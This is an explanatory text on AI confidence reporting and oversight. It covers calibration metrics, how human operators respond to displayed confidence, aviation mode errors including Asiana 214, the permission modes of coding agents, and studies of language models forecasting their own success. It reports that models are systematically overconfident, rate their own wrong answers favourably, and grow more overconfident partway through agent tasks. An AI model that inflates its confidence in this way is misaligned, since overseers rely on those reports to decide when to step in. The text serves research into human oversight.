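The deletion agent reported 97% confidence for most of the accounts it counted as inactive, and 70% for those from the acquired company. An engineer who reads these figures at ten to two needs to know what the agent is unsure about. She also needs to know whether 97% of the accounts marked 97% turn out to be inactive, which nobody can tell from the figure alone.

### Four kinds of uncertainty

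Endsley and Jones distinguish four kinds of uncertainty in a 2012 model that the National Academies committee describes. Data uncertainty arises when inputs are missing, old, noisy, contradictory or from an unreliable source. Comprehension uncertainty comes from the algorithms that combine and classify the data. Projection uncertainty is about what will happen next, and decision uncertainty is about whether a chosen action will have the desired result.

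*An External Cognition Framework for Visualizing Uncertainty in Support of Situation Awareness* (Newton, Fiore and LaViola, 2017) illustrates several of these kinds of uncertainty with a hurricane and a small boat. Suppose a coastguard officer has to decide whether to send a helicopter to such a boat. The last wind reading near it is three hours old (data). Software has combined several weak sensor signals and labelled the result a boat, but it may be wreckage (comprehension). The storm may or may not reach that position within the hour (projection). Even if the data, label and forecast are all right, the helicopter may not be able to lift the crew off in that wind (decision).

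If the officer's screen shows only "70%", she can't tell which of these doubts it reflects, and each one calls for a different response. She could ask for a new wind reading, have someone look at the sensor images, prepare for both paths of the storm, or compare the helicopter with a lifeboat. The deletion agent's 70 in 100 has the same problem. If the doubt comes from blank login dates, the engineer should look for the old company's login records. If it comes from what "inactive" ought to mean for those customers, the engineer should ask a manager, because more records won't help.

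Automation tends to merge these doubts. Endsley and Kiris (1993), in *Information Presentation for Expert Systems in Future Fighter Aircraft*, point out that pilots used to know which sensor a piece of data came from and how far to trust it. An expert system, a program that applies rules to give advice, collects and combines the data itself, so the pilot sees a recommendation but not the weaknesses of its sources.

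How confident a system should be in a fact before acting on it also depends on the consequences of an error. Suppose deleting a live customer's account costs the company 100 times as much as keeping a dead one. Deletion is then worthwhile only if the odds that the account is dead are better than 100 to 1, which means a probability above 99%. The agent's 97% is too low to justify deletion. Conversely, the coastguard officer may have no idea where the storm is going and still be certain that she should radio the boat.

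### Calibration and how to measure it

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of cases in which it is right. To check this, someone has to collect cases with known answers and compare the two. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into groups, or bins, by their confidence, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger bins more weight:

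ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total number of answers. The Brier score needs no bins. It takes each answer's confidence c, subtracts 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, squares the difference and averages the squares:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (c_i − y_i)²

In both cases 0 is perfect.

Suppose a system gives 200 answers at 90% confidence, of which 150 are right, and 100 answers at 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. The first group is 75% accurate, so the gap between its confidence and accuracy is 0.15. The second group has no gap. The expected calibration error (ECE) is (200/300) × 0.15 + (100/300) × 0 = 0.10. For the Brier score, each right answer at 90% adds 0.1² = 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the first group adds 150 × 0.01 + 50 × 0.81 = 42. The second group adds 60 × 0.4² + 40 × 0.6²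 = 24. The Brier score is (42 + 24)/300 = 0.22.

Of the 300 answers, 210 (70%) were right. If the system had reported 70% confidence in every answer, its ECE would have been 0 and its Brier score 0.21. Both scores would have been better than its actual ones, but its confidence reports would not have helped the overseer decide which answers to check.

She needs a measure of ranking for that purpose. The most common is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The lazy system scores 0.5 and the original system about 0.58, so the original system's two confidence levels carry a little information.

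None of these scores carries over automatically to new material. The company could phone the owners of a few hundred old accounts and find that the agent's 97 is accurate, but this would be no evidence about accounts from another company that records logins differently.

### Where the number comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. These probabilities are the easiest source of a confidence figure. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36. Long answers would get tiny products, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which here is the cube root of 0.36, or 0.71. This figure measures how likely the wording is, so a model that splits its probability between "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" gives each a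 modest figure, although both mean the same thing.

Another method asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how often the answers agree. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an answer that appears in 6 of 10 samples and so gets a confidence of 0.6. The experimenters used a language model to group short written answers with the same meaning, which deals with the Canberra problem. The method takes several times as much computation as a single answer, and it fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) describes a partial remedy from earlier research, which is to compare answers from different models, because they often make different mistakes.

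The simplest method, which researchers call verbalised confidence, is to ask the model for a probability along with its answer. It works with any model, including one whose token probabilities the developer keeps private, and people can read the result without special training. But the model generates the figure as text, like the rest of its answer, so "90%" is not calculated from a count of past successes.

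The last method uses a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input and estimates whether the answer is right. Someone has to train it on questions with known answers and needs access to the inside of the model. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites a finding by Miao and Ungar that a model's activations contain one signal related to calibration and another related to the confidence it states, and that the two point in unrelated directions. If so, a probe could pick up doubt that the stated figure leaves out. (Whether a model's reports match its internal states is a larger question, with a section of its own.)

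All four methods examine the model, so they mostly miss uncertainty about the outside world. Suppose the deletion agent's copy of the database is eight hours old and a customer logged in this evening. Ten samples based on that copy will all agree, and the token probabilities may be close to 1. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) argues that looking inside a model cannot estimate the uncertainty that comes from unreliable tools and a changing environment. The age of the copy is a more useful measure of data uncertainty than any of the four figures.

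### How well calibrated language models are

*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) compared stated probabilities with token probabilities for identical answers. The study covered 20 combinations of five open models, with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, and four sets of questions. For each answer, Kim and Kang held fixed the text, the stated probability and the verdict on its correctness. They computed the probability of the answer's tokens after different preceding text, including the bare question and the full prompt that had produced the answer.

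| Source of the confidence figure | Average ECE (lower is better) | Average AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability stated by the model | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

An ECE of 0.433 means that stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by 43 percentage points on average. The token probabilities were off by 31 points, which is still far too large an error to read them as percentages. For the same answers from the same models, their errors were nearly equal in size after the two prompts but usually opposite in direction. After the bare question, the average token score was 0.149, and the scores were underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations, falling below the model's accuracy. After the original prompt, the average was 0.732, and the scores were overconfident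 in all 20.

The choice of introduction also changed which method scored better in 8 of the 20 combinations on ECE and in 8 on AUROC, counting only changes too large to be noise. This may help to explain why earlier studies disagree. Kim and Kang describe three of them. Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that stated figures were better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, Ni and colleagues found that token probabilities were better for less common questions, and Xiong and colleagues found that agreement among samples was better than stated confidence. A supplier's report that its model's confidence is "well calibrated" is therefore of little use to a buyer unless it also describes the prompt, the questions and the measure.

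Kim and Kang also gave the models answers to rate. Their stated confidence barely differed between correct answers and plausible wrong ones, and was skewed towards their own wrong answers. This matters to anyone planning to have a model check its own work.

Small models often give nearly the same confidence figure for everything. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites work by Cacioli on instruction-trained models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. When asked only for a percentage, these models reported close to maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. The spread of a model's probabilities over possible next tokens was much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Kim and Kang's main models are in the same size range, so their averages shouldn't be read as a score for the strongest commercial systems, although the effect of the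 introduction also appeared in four larger models of up to 72 billion parameters.

### What later training does

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then to follow instructions and solve problems. The later training can make its calibration worse. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, cites growing evidence that language models are systematically overconfident, and two studies in which reinforcement learning worsened their calibration. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to produce high-scoring ones. If the score depends only on correctness, a wrong answer given with 99% confidence gets the same score as one given with 55%, so the training does not reward the model for reporting doubt.

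Developers can penalize misplaced confidence during training by adding a term such as the Brier score. If the true chance of being right is p and the model states c, the expected penalty is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c², which is smallest when c equals p. With a true chance of 70%, stating 70% gives an average penalty of 0.21 and stating 100% gives 0.30. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Training with such a score rewards the model for stating its true chance of being right, but only on the kinds of question that the training covers.

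*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports how much a training method called CalibSFT improves the calibration of a model's confidence figures. One of its tests asks the model for a confidence, then averages over the ten possible first digits after the decimal point, weighted by the probability the model gives each, instead of using the number it writes. If the model gives a probability of 0.7 to a figure in the nineties and 0.3 to one in the sixties, the result is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.86. On questions unlike those in the training, the Brier score of these averages fell from 0.312 before training to 0.228 after, where lower is better. A system that always states 50% scores 0.25, so the averages were worse than that before the training and a little better afterwards.

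Another test took several answers to each question, chose the most common one and averaged the model's stated confidence in it. Calibration training reduced the ECE from 0.176 to 0.097 on familiar kinds of question and from 0.305 to 0.182 on unfamiliar ones. The error on unfamiliar questions after training was still about as large as the error on familiar ones before it, and overseers most need good confidence figures when the system meets something new.

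A model can also be trained to state the confidence figure that repeated sampling would have given, which takes less computation because the model answers once instead of ten times. The 2025 paper on fine-tuned uncertainty uses agreement among samples as its training target. This method does not always work. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tried it on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and reports a negative result for its preregistered experiment, followed by a "post-hoc rescue". Because that fix was found after the results were in, it needs a fresh test before anyone relies on it.

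### Confidence over a long task

Suppose an agent has to take 50 steps, each with an independent 98% chance of being right, and a single wrong step ruins the job. Its chance of success is 0.98^50, or about 36%. An overseer who sees only the 98% reported for each step could miss that the job will probably fail.

Multiplying the confidence for each step to get the chance that a whole job succeeds is valid only if the errors are independent. An agent's errors usually aren't, because each step builds on earlier ones. Suppose an agent does 100 jobs of 50 steps each. If it misreads its instructions in 2 jobs, gets every step of those jobs wrong and makes no other mistakes, it is right on 98% of steps and 98% of its jobs succeed. If it instead gets exactly one step wrong in every job, it is again right on 98% of steps, but every job fails. A reported confidence of 98% per step is perfectly calibrated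 in both cases.

A mixture of easy and hard jobs is more realistic. Suppose 90% of jobs are familiar and 10% are unfamiliar, and the agent gets 99.5% of steps right on the familiar jobs and 84.5% right on the unfamiliar ones. The average over all steps is still 98%. About 78% of the familiar jobs succeed and almost none of the unfamiliar ones do, so the overall success rate is 70%. An overseer would gain more from knowing which kind of job is running than from a better estimate of the average.

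Lin and colleagues prove that calibration at each step does not guarantee calibration over the whole task, and show that the error from multiplying the figures for each step depends on how strongly the errors are correlated. They found that errors at different steps were correlated in records of real agents, from four models with up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently do better than a crude baseline that used only the number of the current step.

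Lin and colleagues recommend measuring calibration separately at several checkpoints during a task instead of averaging across them. Suppose an agent estimates a 60% chance of success at both step 10 and step 40, but 80% of the runs it rates at step 10 succeed and only 40% of those it rates at step 40 do. If it rates the same number of runs at each step, the average confidence and the average success rate are both 60%, so the calibration error is zero. Measured separately, the error is 0.20 at each checkpoint. In their experiments, averaging hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the task, when an overseer has the least time to act.

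Correcting errors raises the chance of completing a long task more than a modest gain in accuracy would. If the agent runs tests that catch nine in ten of its errors, and it repairs each of these before going on, the error rate falls from 2% to 0.2% per step and the chance of completing 50 independent steps rises from 36% to 90%. If the tests catch only half, the chance rises to about 60%. A programming agent can often work this way, because a failed test reveals an error and the agent can rewrite the code, but the deletion agent cannot restore an account. A second check by the same model will also catch fewer than nine in ten errors if the model misreads the instructions the same way both times.

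A confidence figure at the end of a task may be of little use, because an agent can repeat or compound an error before a person notices it, as Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) note in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*. Lin and colleagues add that an overseer needs to know both the chance of failure and whether acting now would change the outcome. An agent with a 40% chance of failing at a draft report can carry on, since the overseer will read the draft anyway. But a 1% chance of deleting the wrong folder is a reason to stop the agent, provided she hears about the risk before the deletion.

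### What displayed confidence does to people

In 1990 Selcon, who worked on decision aids for fast military jets, ran two studies in which people made driving and navigation decisions with and without a computer's probabilities for the options. When the probabilities clearly favoured one option, people decided faster and felt more confident, and they remembered the details of the decision just as well. When the probabilities were very close, people took longer. (The National Academies report says decisions were slower when confidence was high, which does not match Selcon's abstract.) A near tie is a good reason to look at the options again, so the delay isn't necessarily bad, but a pilot may not have the time.

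Endsley and Kiris then compared ways of displaying the figures. They gave 45 US Air Force pilots and 45 students ten air combat scenarios and six driving problems, each with three options and a simulated expert system's advice. Separate groups saw the system's confidence as percentages, words, bars or ranks, and another group saw no confidence information.

| How the display gave confidence | Average decision time |
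|---|---|
| Words: high, medium or low | 10.0 seconds |
| Ranks: 1, 2 or 3 | 12.3 seconds |
| Not at all | 12.9 seconds |
| Bars | 14.0 seconds |
| Percentages | 14.7 seconds |

People decided significantly faster when the system expressed its confidence in words than in any other condition. Overall, decision times with percentages and bars did not differ significantly from those with no confidence information, but both formats slowed people down in the aircraft task. The statistical analysis treated 1,425 decisions by 90 people as independent, so the differences are probably less certain than they look.

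No form of confidence information improved people's choices. In the aircraft task, students picked an option other than the best one 42% of the time, compared with 23% for pilots. The students had no flying experience to weigh against the system's advice, and they were as likely to pick a low-probability option with the probabilities shown as without them. Endsley and Kiris suggested that the students may not have trusted the system or may not have cared about an imaginary air battle. They advised expressing confidence in words when people have to decide quickly, and questioned whether systems should show probabilities at all.

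When a system reports its confidence in words, a reader can't tell where "high" begins. An engineer might take it to mean 99% when the designer meant 80%. A display could show the word and keep the figure one click away, along with a definition based on past results. For example, "high" could be defined as "right at least 95 times in 100 last month".

The evidence from driving is more encouraging. In *Automation Transparency* (2019), Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues put 34 drivers in a simulated car that drove itself along a motorway for 20 minutes, through intermittent fog, while the drivers searched for shapes on a tablet. One group had a display that showed the car's uncertainty as a beating heart, and the other group had no such display. The heart rate ranged from 50 beats a minute in clear weather to 140 in thick fog, and the display turned red for half a second whenever the rate rose.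 Near the end, the car asked every driver to take over, seven seconds before it would have hit a stopped vehicle.

Drivers with the heartbeat display were on average 2.8 seconds from impact at the worst moment, compared with 1.6 seconds for drivers without it, and they swerved less sharply. They did not take over significantly faster, so they probably did better because they had looked at the road beforehand. Both groups could see the fog, but as it thickened, drivers with the display trusted the car less, while the other drivers' trust did not change. The display seems to have shown drivers that bad weather made the sensors less reliable.

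With the display, drivers also had to make more effort and completed fewer searches, even in clear weather. They spent about 12% of the time before the request to take over looking at the display. The test also favored the display, because the only failure came when the heart was beating at its fastest. The experiment did not include a failure in clear weather, which would have shown whether a slow heartbeat makes drivers less ready to take over.

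A larger experiment did examine what happens when a system is confident and wrong. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) had 131 students choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, with advice that was right 75% of the time. Some also saw whether the system was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and learned in training that these meant 90% and 60%. The labels were accurate, but overall they did not improve participants' accuracy, speed, workload or trust.

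The students did use the labels. When the label was "highly", they decided faster and accepted more of the correct advice, but caught fewer errors. When it was "somewhat", they caught more errors but also rejected more good advice. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out. This isn't so surprising, because with only two options, someone who cannot check advice that is right 60% of the time still does better to accept it than to choose the other option. The label could help only by showing people where to check more carefully, and they apparently did not check well enough to benefit.

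An earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, which the 2024 paper discusses, studied pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. The system's advice was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and only 25% of the time when it was low. Pilots who saw the current confidence were less likely to follow bad advice than those who knew only the system's overall reliability. Some rejected all advice marked low confidence, which works well if that advice is right 25% of the time but would be a mistake if it were right 60% of the time. A confidence figure seems most likely to improve decisions when it falls below the point where the person should do something else. The coastguard officer and the engineer have different thresholds, so the same figure could help one of them and not the other.

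High confidence is risky even when it is accurate. At 90% confidence, one answer in ten is wrong, and people are least ready to find those errors. *Cooperative Human-Computer Decision Making* describes an experiment in which people had to accept or reject an automated diagnosis of a computer network. The higher the displayed confidence, the more likely they were to accept a wrong diagnosis, and the less information they examined before deciding. Checking less often is a sensible way to save time if all errors are equally serious, but not if the confident errors include one that shuts down a hospital's network.

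The advisers in these experiments were not language models, so it is hard to know how far the results carry over. A language model's wording can suggest confidence even when nobody asks for a figure. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) counts hedging and refusals to answer as separate signals, and notes that users rely on these and on stated confidence, while token probabilities matter more to analysts and to software that decides which answers to pass on. A model can do well on one signal and badly on another. If a model attaches "95% sure" to nearly everything, experienced users may learn to ignore it, but new users have no reason to and may check less, as the people diagnosing the network did. For the deletion job, the company would do better to leave the model's figure off the screen and show the share of similar accounts that turned out to be inactive when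 staff phoned the customers. For the accounts from the acquired company, whose customers nobody has phoned yet, the screen should show "not checked" instead of a percentage.

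## The system's mode, and what it can and cannot do here

An error rate of 3% would matter little if the deletion agent were only rehearsing, because it would just list the accounts to delete, and the engineer could read the list in the morning. In live mode, with the same orders and confidence, the agent deletes them. The engineer therefore needs the fifth line of its report ("live deletion, not rehearsal; no approval required between batches") before she can judge the confidence figures above it. The sixth line, on what the agent can do, also depends on the mode, because an agent in rehearsal can't delete anything.

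### Mode errors in the cockpit

Someone who types a password with caps lock on makes what Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, call a mode error. The person carries out an intention in the way that suits one mode while the device is in another. Researchers first studied mode errors in simple devices such as word processors, and Sarter and Woods then studied them in highly automated airliners. In one such aircraft, pilots used the same display to enter either a rate or an angle of descent, depending on its mode, and a rate of 2,500 feet a minute looked almost the same as an angle of 2.5 degrees. At 140 knots, a common approach speed, descending at 2.5 degrees means losing about 620 feet a minute, so a pilot who confused the two could descend four times as fast as intended.

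A word processor changes mode only when its user does something. An airliner's flight management system, which can fly the aircraft from take-off to landing, also changes mode when the aircraft reaches a programmed altitude, or to keep the pilot from putting the aircraft into an unsafe state. Because the mode can change without the pilot touching anything, the pilot can lose track of it, and the resulting error is often a failure to step in.

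Some commands change the mode as a side effect. Sarter and Woods give the example of an airliner that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990. It was in "open descent" mode, which sets the engines to idle and ignores any altitude limits the pilots have programmed. Pilots could enter this mode in at least three ways. One was to select a lower altitude, but this changed the mode only if the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previously selected altitude. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not realise how close he was to that altitude, so he had no reason to look for a mode change. The crew discovered the mode ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

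Sarter and Woods also used a simulator to test how well 20 airline pilots understood the automation. When the pilots had to abandon a take-off, 65% did not realise that the autothrottle was controlling the engines, and only four of the 20 managed the automation completely correctly. One of those four said he had simply followed the standard procedure. Some pilots could describe the active modes correctly afterwards, so they had the knowledge but did not use it in time. Later in the flight, the pilots had to leave the automatic approach mode quickly to avoid a collision, and 14 of them believed in at least one method that would not have worked.

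The experimenters designed the flight to expose such gaps, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary flights. The study also did not compare the existing displays with better ones. Sarter and Woods blame both the pilots' faulty mental models and displays that were hard to interpret, and their first suggestion is fewer and simpler modes. They concede that designers may be unable to do this because customers want different features.

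### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of its 291 passengers died. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) identifies the pilot's accidental deactivation of automatic speed control as one of the probable causes.

The 777's autothrottle moves the levers that control engine thrust. In speed mode, it adds or removes power to keep the airspeed the pilots have set. In thrust mode, it supplies the power for a climb or descent. In hold mode, its motors are off and the levers stay where they are.

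The aircraft was too high, and the captain at the controls, who was still training on the 777, wanted to descend faster. He selected flight level change, a mode that takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the control panel. Less than a minute earlier he had set that altitude to 3,000 feet, in case the crew had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was at about 1,550 feet, so the automation began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, and this override put the autothrottle into hold mode, which nobody had selected. From then on, no automatic system was controlling the airspeed.

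The pilot James Albright's case study quotes the accident report at length, including what the captain told investigators. The captain believed that the autothrottle would always maintain the selected speed as long as it was on, and that it would take over again when he let go of the levers. He did not understand why it hadn't. The instructor beside him noticed the low speed at about 200 feet and thought the autothrottle was broken, but it was working as Boeing had designed it.

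The display was correct throughout. At the top of each pilot's main screen, "HOLD" replaced "THR" and had a green box around it for ten seconds. None of the three pilots in the cockpit remembered seeing the change. At that moment, the two at the controls were talking briefly about another device, the flight director. Albright doubts that the display was as clear as investigators tend to assume, because "HOLD" is a small word among many other things that compete for attention.

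The word "HOLD" was also ambiguous. It had been on the screen five minutes earlier, when it was harmless because the autopilot was controlling the speed by raising and lowering the nose. After the captain disconnected the autopilot, "HOLD" meant that nothing automatic was controlling the speed. If the display had read "no automatic speed control," the crew would not have had to work that out from two separate modes.

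The crew also nearly fixed the problem by accident. Asiana pilots had an informal habit of switching off both flight directors during a visual approach and then switching one back on. On this approach, the two were never off at the same time. If they had been, the autothrottle would have returned to speed mode and held 137 knots. The NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides from the investigation, notes that the aircraft's manuals did not mention this reset.

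Some other experienced pilots also misunderstood the autothrottle. Investigators asked four other Asiana captains, all instructors, what it would do after a similar override. Two answered correctly, one got it wrong and one did not know. FlightGlobal reports that a test pilot for the US aviation regulator, flying a Boeing 787 with a similar autothrottle, did not understand the feature either. The NTSB recommended that the regulator require Boeing to improve its training on autothrottle modes. But the NTSB also blamed the crew for not watching the airspeed indicator, which showed the speed falling all the way down. If they had watched it, they could have added power without knowing anything about hold mode.

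### The modes of a language-model agent

Agents have no thrust levers, but they do have settings that give the same instruction different results.

| Setting | Instruction | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | "Fix this bug" | A proposed change, or changed files |
| Attached tools | "Tell the customer" | A draft, or an email that has gone out |
| Network access | "Install this package" | An error, or new code from the internet |
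| Test or live system | "Delete the old accounts" | Invented records gone, or real ones |
| Model running | "Review this contract" | Work of different quality, with different typical mistakes |

The documentation for current coding agents describes many such settings. The modes in Anthropic's Claude Code include one that approves nearly every action, one that approves file edits, and one that never asks the user and so refuses anything that would need approval. A developer who builds on Claude Code can mark a custom tool "always ask", but in three of the modes, Claude Code can still approve the tool's use before the developer's own approval code runs, and in the mode that never asks, it refuses to use the tool.

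A mode's name may not fully describe what the system can do in it. Claude Code does not normally approve changes to certain protected files automatically. According to Anthropic, it does so in the mode that bypasses permissions, and also in plan mode if the user started the session with bypassing available. Two engineers could therefore both see "plan" on their screens but have different protection. Similarly, the practical meaning of "HOLD" depended on whether the autopilot was on.

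OpenAI explains that the sandbox mode of its coding agent, Codex, limits what the agent can technically do, while a separate approval policy determines when it must ask before acting. An overseer needs to know both settings, because an agent that never asks is fairly safe if it can only read files but much less safe if it has full access. She also needs to know who gives the approvals. OpenAI's published configuration for its own use of Codex sets the reviewer to "auto_review", so "approval required" apparently doesn't guarantee that a person looks at each request.

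Codex also changes mode without a command. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the cloud version can use the network while it sets up its workspace, then goes offline by default before the agent starts work. This change is to a safer mode, and a person who misses it will at worst not understand why a download failed.

The software should generally interrupt the overseer when a change removes a check or protection she may be relying on, or gives the agent a new way to affect the world. Examples include moving from a test database to a live one, opening network access, and switching off approvals. Replacing the model in the middle of a task also calls for an interruption, since what the overseer has learned about the first model may not apply to the second. When a change only takes away abilities, a line in the log is usually enough, unless she was counting on the lost ability.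 The autothrottle's change to hold was such an exception, because the crew was counting on the ability it took away.

Current products mostly show the mode and leave the user to notice it. Claude Code displays the active mode in a status bar. When an organisation has not made automatic mode the default, a terminal session also shows a message saying so, but the VS Code extension does not, according to Anthropic's documentation. The omission is minor because the session starts in the more cautious manual mode, but it shows that two people using the same agent may not get the same messages.

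An overseer who is looking elsewhere will miss an announcement that disappears after ten seconds. A notice could stay on the screen until the overseer acknowledges it, but people who have to acknowledge twenty notices a day soon do it without reading. Limits that hold in every mode are a better protection where they are possible. In Claude Code, a rule that forbids an action blocks it even in the mode that bypasses permissions. If the company forbids its agent to touch the billing database, the rule protects the billing records even when the engineer is wrong about the mode.

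The software that enforces the system's mode should also report it. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, a model that inferred its mode from its instructions would have reported the wrong one.

### What it can do in general and what it can do now

The Asiana captain also expected the autothrottle to add power by itself if the aircraft got too slow. The 777 has this feature, but the autothrottle was in hold mode at the time, and the feature was not available in that mode, according to an NTSB investigator quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation.

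Developers and manufacturers usually describe abilities in general terms. An aircraft manual gives an operating envelope, the range of speeds, weights and weather in which the aircraft can fly safely. The developer of a language model may publish a system card, which reports the model's test results and known weaknesses. These documents stay the same until someone revises them, and the overseer can read them before the work starts.

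Endsley's item is "ability to perform tasks in the present context", so the system must report what it can do under current conditions. A manual might permit landing in crosswinds of up to 30 knots, but the pilot needs to know that the wind is now 34. Similarly, the deletion agent might be documented as able to identify inactive accounts from login dates, but its overseers need to know that it can't do so for the next 2,100 accounts, because many of their dates are blank. Software can produce this warning by checking tonight's data against a prepared list of what the method needs, though the list won't cover unfamiliar inputs.

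Even safety systems are designed for particular conditions. The 777's low-airspeed alert, for example, was designed for cruising flight. The NTSB concluded that such an alert may be ineffective during an approach, when it would need to account for the aircraft's height and how long the engines take to respond.

### When a handover comes too late

A live estimate is most useful when it makes the system hand the task to a person before it reaches its limit. The system predicts how long it has until it can no longer cope, and compares this with the time the person needs:

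time needed = time to notice + time to understand + time to act + time for the machine to respond

The system should hand over control while the predicted time until it reaches its limit is still longer than the time the person needs to take over. Suppose a self-driving car can stay in its lane only where there are lane markings, and a map shows roadworks without markings 600 metres ahead. At 30 metres a second, the car will reach them in 20 seconds. A driver who needs eight seconds to look up, understand the road and steer has enough time. If the car has no map and its cameras first detect the missing markings at 90 metres, she has only three seconds, so the warning comes too late even though it is just as accurate.

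The timings in the Asiana report, as Albright reproduces them, show how much time each possible warning would have given the crew.

| Event | Seconds before impact |
|---|---|
| Autothrottle changes to hold | 77 |
| Aircraft passes 500 feet with engines at idle, descending too fast | 35 |
| Speed falls below the reference speed for landing, 132 knots | 27 |
| Instructor sees 120 knots | about 18 |
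| Low-speed alert sounds | 11 |
| Crew adds power | about 7 |

Tests showed that the aircraft would probably have cleared the ground if the crew had begun to climb away 11 seconds before impact. The alert sounded at almost exactly that point, and the crew took about four seconds to respond. With the same reaction time, they would have needed the alert about 15 seconds before impact. A warning when the speed fell below 132 knots would have come 12 seconds earlier than that.

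Even if an alarm had sounded earlier, at 500 feet, the crew might have ignored it. Asiana already required crews to abandon a landing if the approach was not stable at 500 feet, and this approach was not stable. But according to industry statistics in the NTSB's report, crews continue about 97% of unstable approaches to a landing. Most of those landings presumably end well enough, so crews learn that they can ignore the rule.

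Unlike a Boeing 777, a software agent can often stop and wait. If the deletion agent pauses at 2 a.m., the company loses a few hours. But an agent can stop safely only between steps that leave the system in working order. If it stops halfway through moving a database, customers may be unable to log in. The agent therefore has to judge whether it can finish such a step before starting it. In 2022, the National Academies committee posed the research question of whether an AI system could develop enough awareness of its own limits to improve handovers. Experiments with language models have since given part of an answer.

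### Language models predicting their own success

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested predictions that models make before they attempt a task. Most earlier work asked models how sure they were of an answer they had already given. The estimate made before the attempt is the useful one for a handover.

In the first experiment, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks, then attempted the tasks separately. Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved. Most did better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't. Newer and more capable models were generally no better at this, although each Claude model was better than the one before.

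The second experiment tested whether models learn from failure. Each model received nine offers of work in a row and could accept or decline each. It earned a dollar for each accepted task it solved and lost a dollar for each one it failed. The experimenters chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them, and kept the record of earlier offers, attempts and results in its context. They ran 512 sequences for each model.

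If p is the chance of success, accepting an offer is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 dollars on average. A model that estimates p at 80% accepts, because its expected gain is 60 cents. If the true figure is 50%, it gains nothing on average. A model that could perfectly predict its own successes would accept only the half of the tasks it could solve, and earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

All the models still predicted a success rate above 50% at the ninth offer, despite having failed half of the time. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its predictions, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its predictions only somewhat, but by the fifth offer it was accepting about half of the work, and its profit rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience. Claude Opus 4, a larger model, did worse than all the Sonnets.

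The models that earned more had barely improved at telling good offers from bad ones. Suppose a model estimates a 90% chance of success on half of the offers and 70% on the rest, but its true success rates are 65% and 35%. It accepts everything and earns nothing. After a few failures it lowers its estimates to 80% and 55%, and because it is cautious, it declines anything below 60%. It now earns an average of 30 cents on each offer it accepts, although it is still overconfident and ranks the offers as before. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, so the models lost money because of those estimates.

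The third experiment used 499 longer tasks in which an agent had to repair real software. Each of ten models could make up to 70 tool calls, and after each call it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident on average as it worked, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models got to know the task. The Sonnets quickly gained confidence on tasks they would go on to solve, which was useful at first. But their confidence also rose slowly on tasks they would fail, and late in the work their estimates separated the two groups less well than at the start. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident. Models that reason at length before they answer did no better than the others.

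This fits Lin and colleagues' 2026 finding that agents' stated confidence was not consistently more accurate than a guess based on the current step number. Together, the two results give little support for letting an agent decide for itself, halfway through a job, whether to call for help. A forecast made at the beginning may be more useful than one made after thirty steps, though most people would expect the opposite from a human colleague.

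The results have limits. The newest models tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, and later ones may do better. The first two experiments switched off hidden reasoning, because a model that reasons first can solve a short task before estimating its chance of success. The automatic tests used for grading can reject correct code, which would make models look more overconfident than they are. The experiments had no human programmers for comparison, though Barkan and colleagues cite a study by Cash and colleagues in which models judged their own chances on trivia and drawings about as well as people did, or better.

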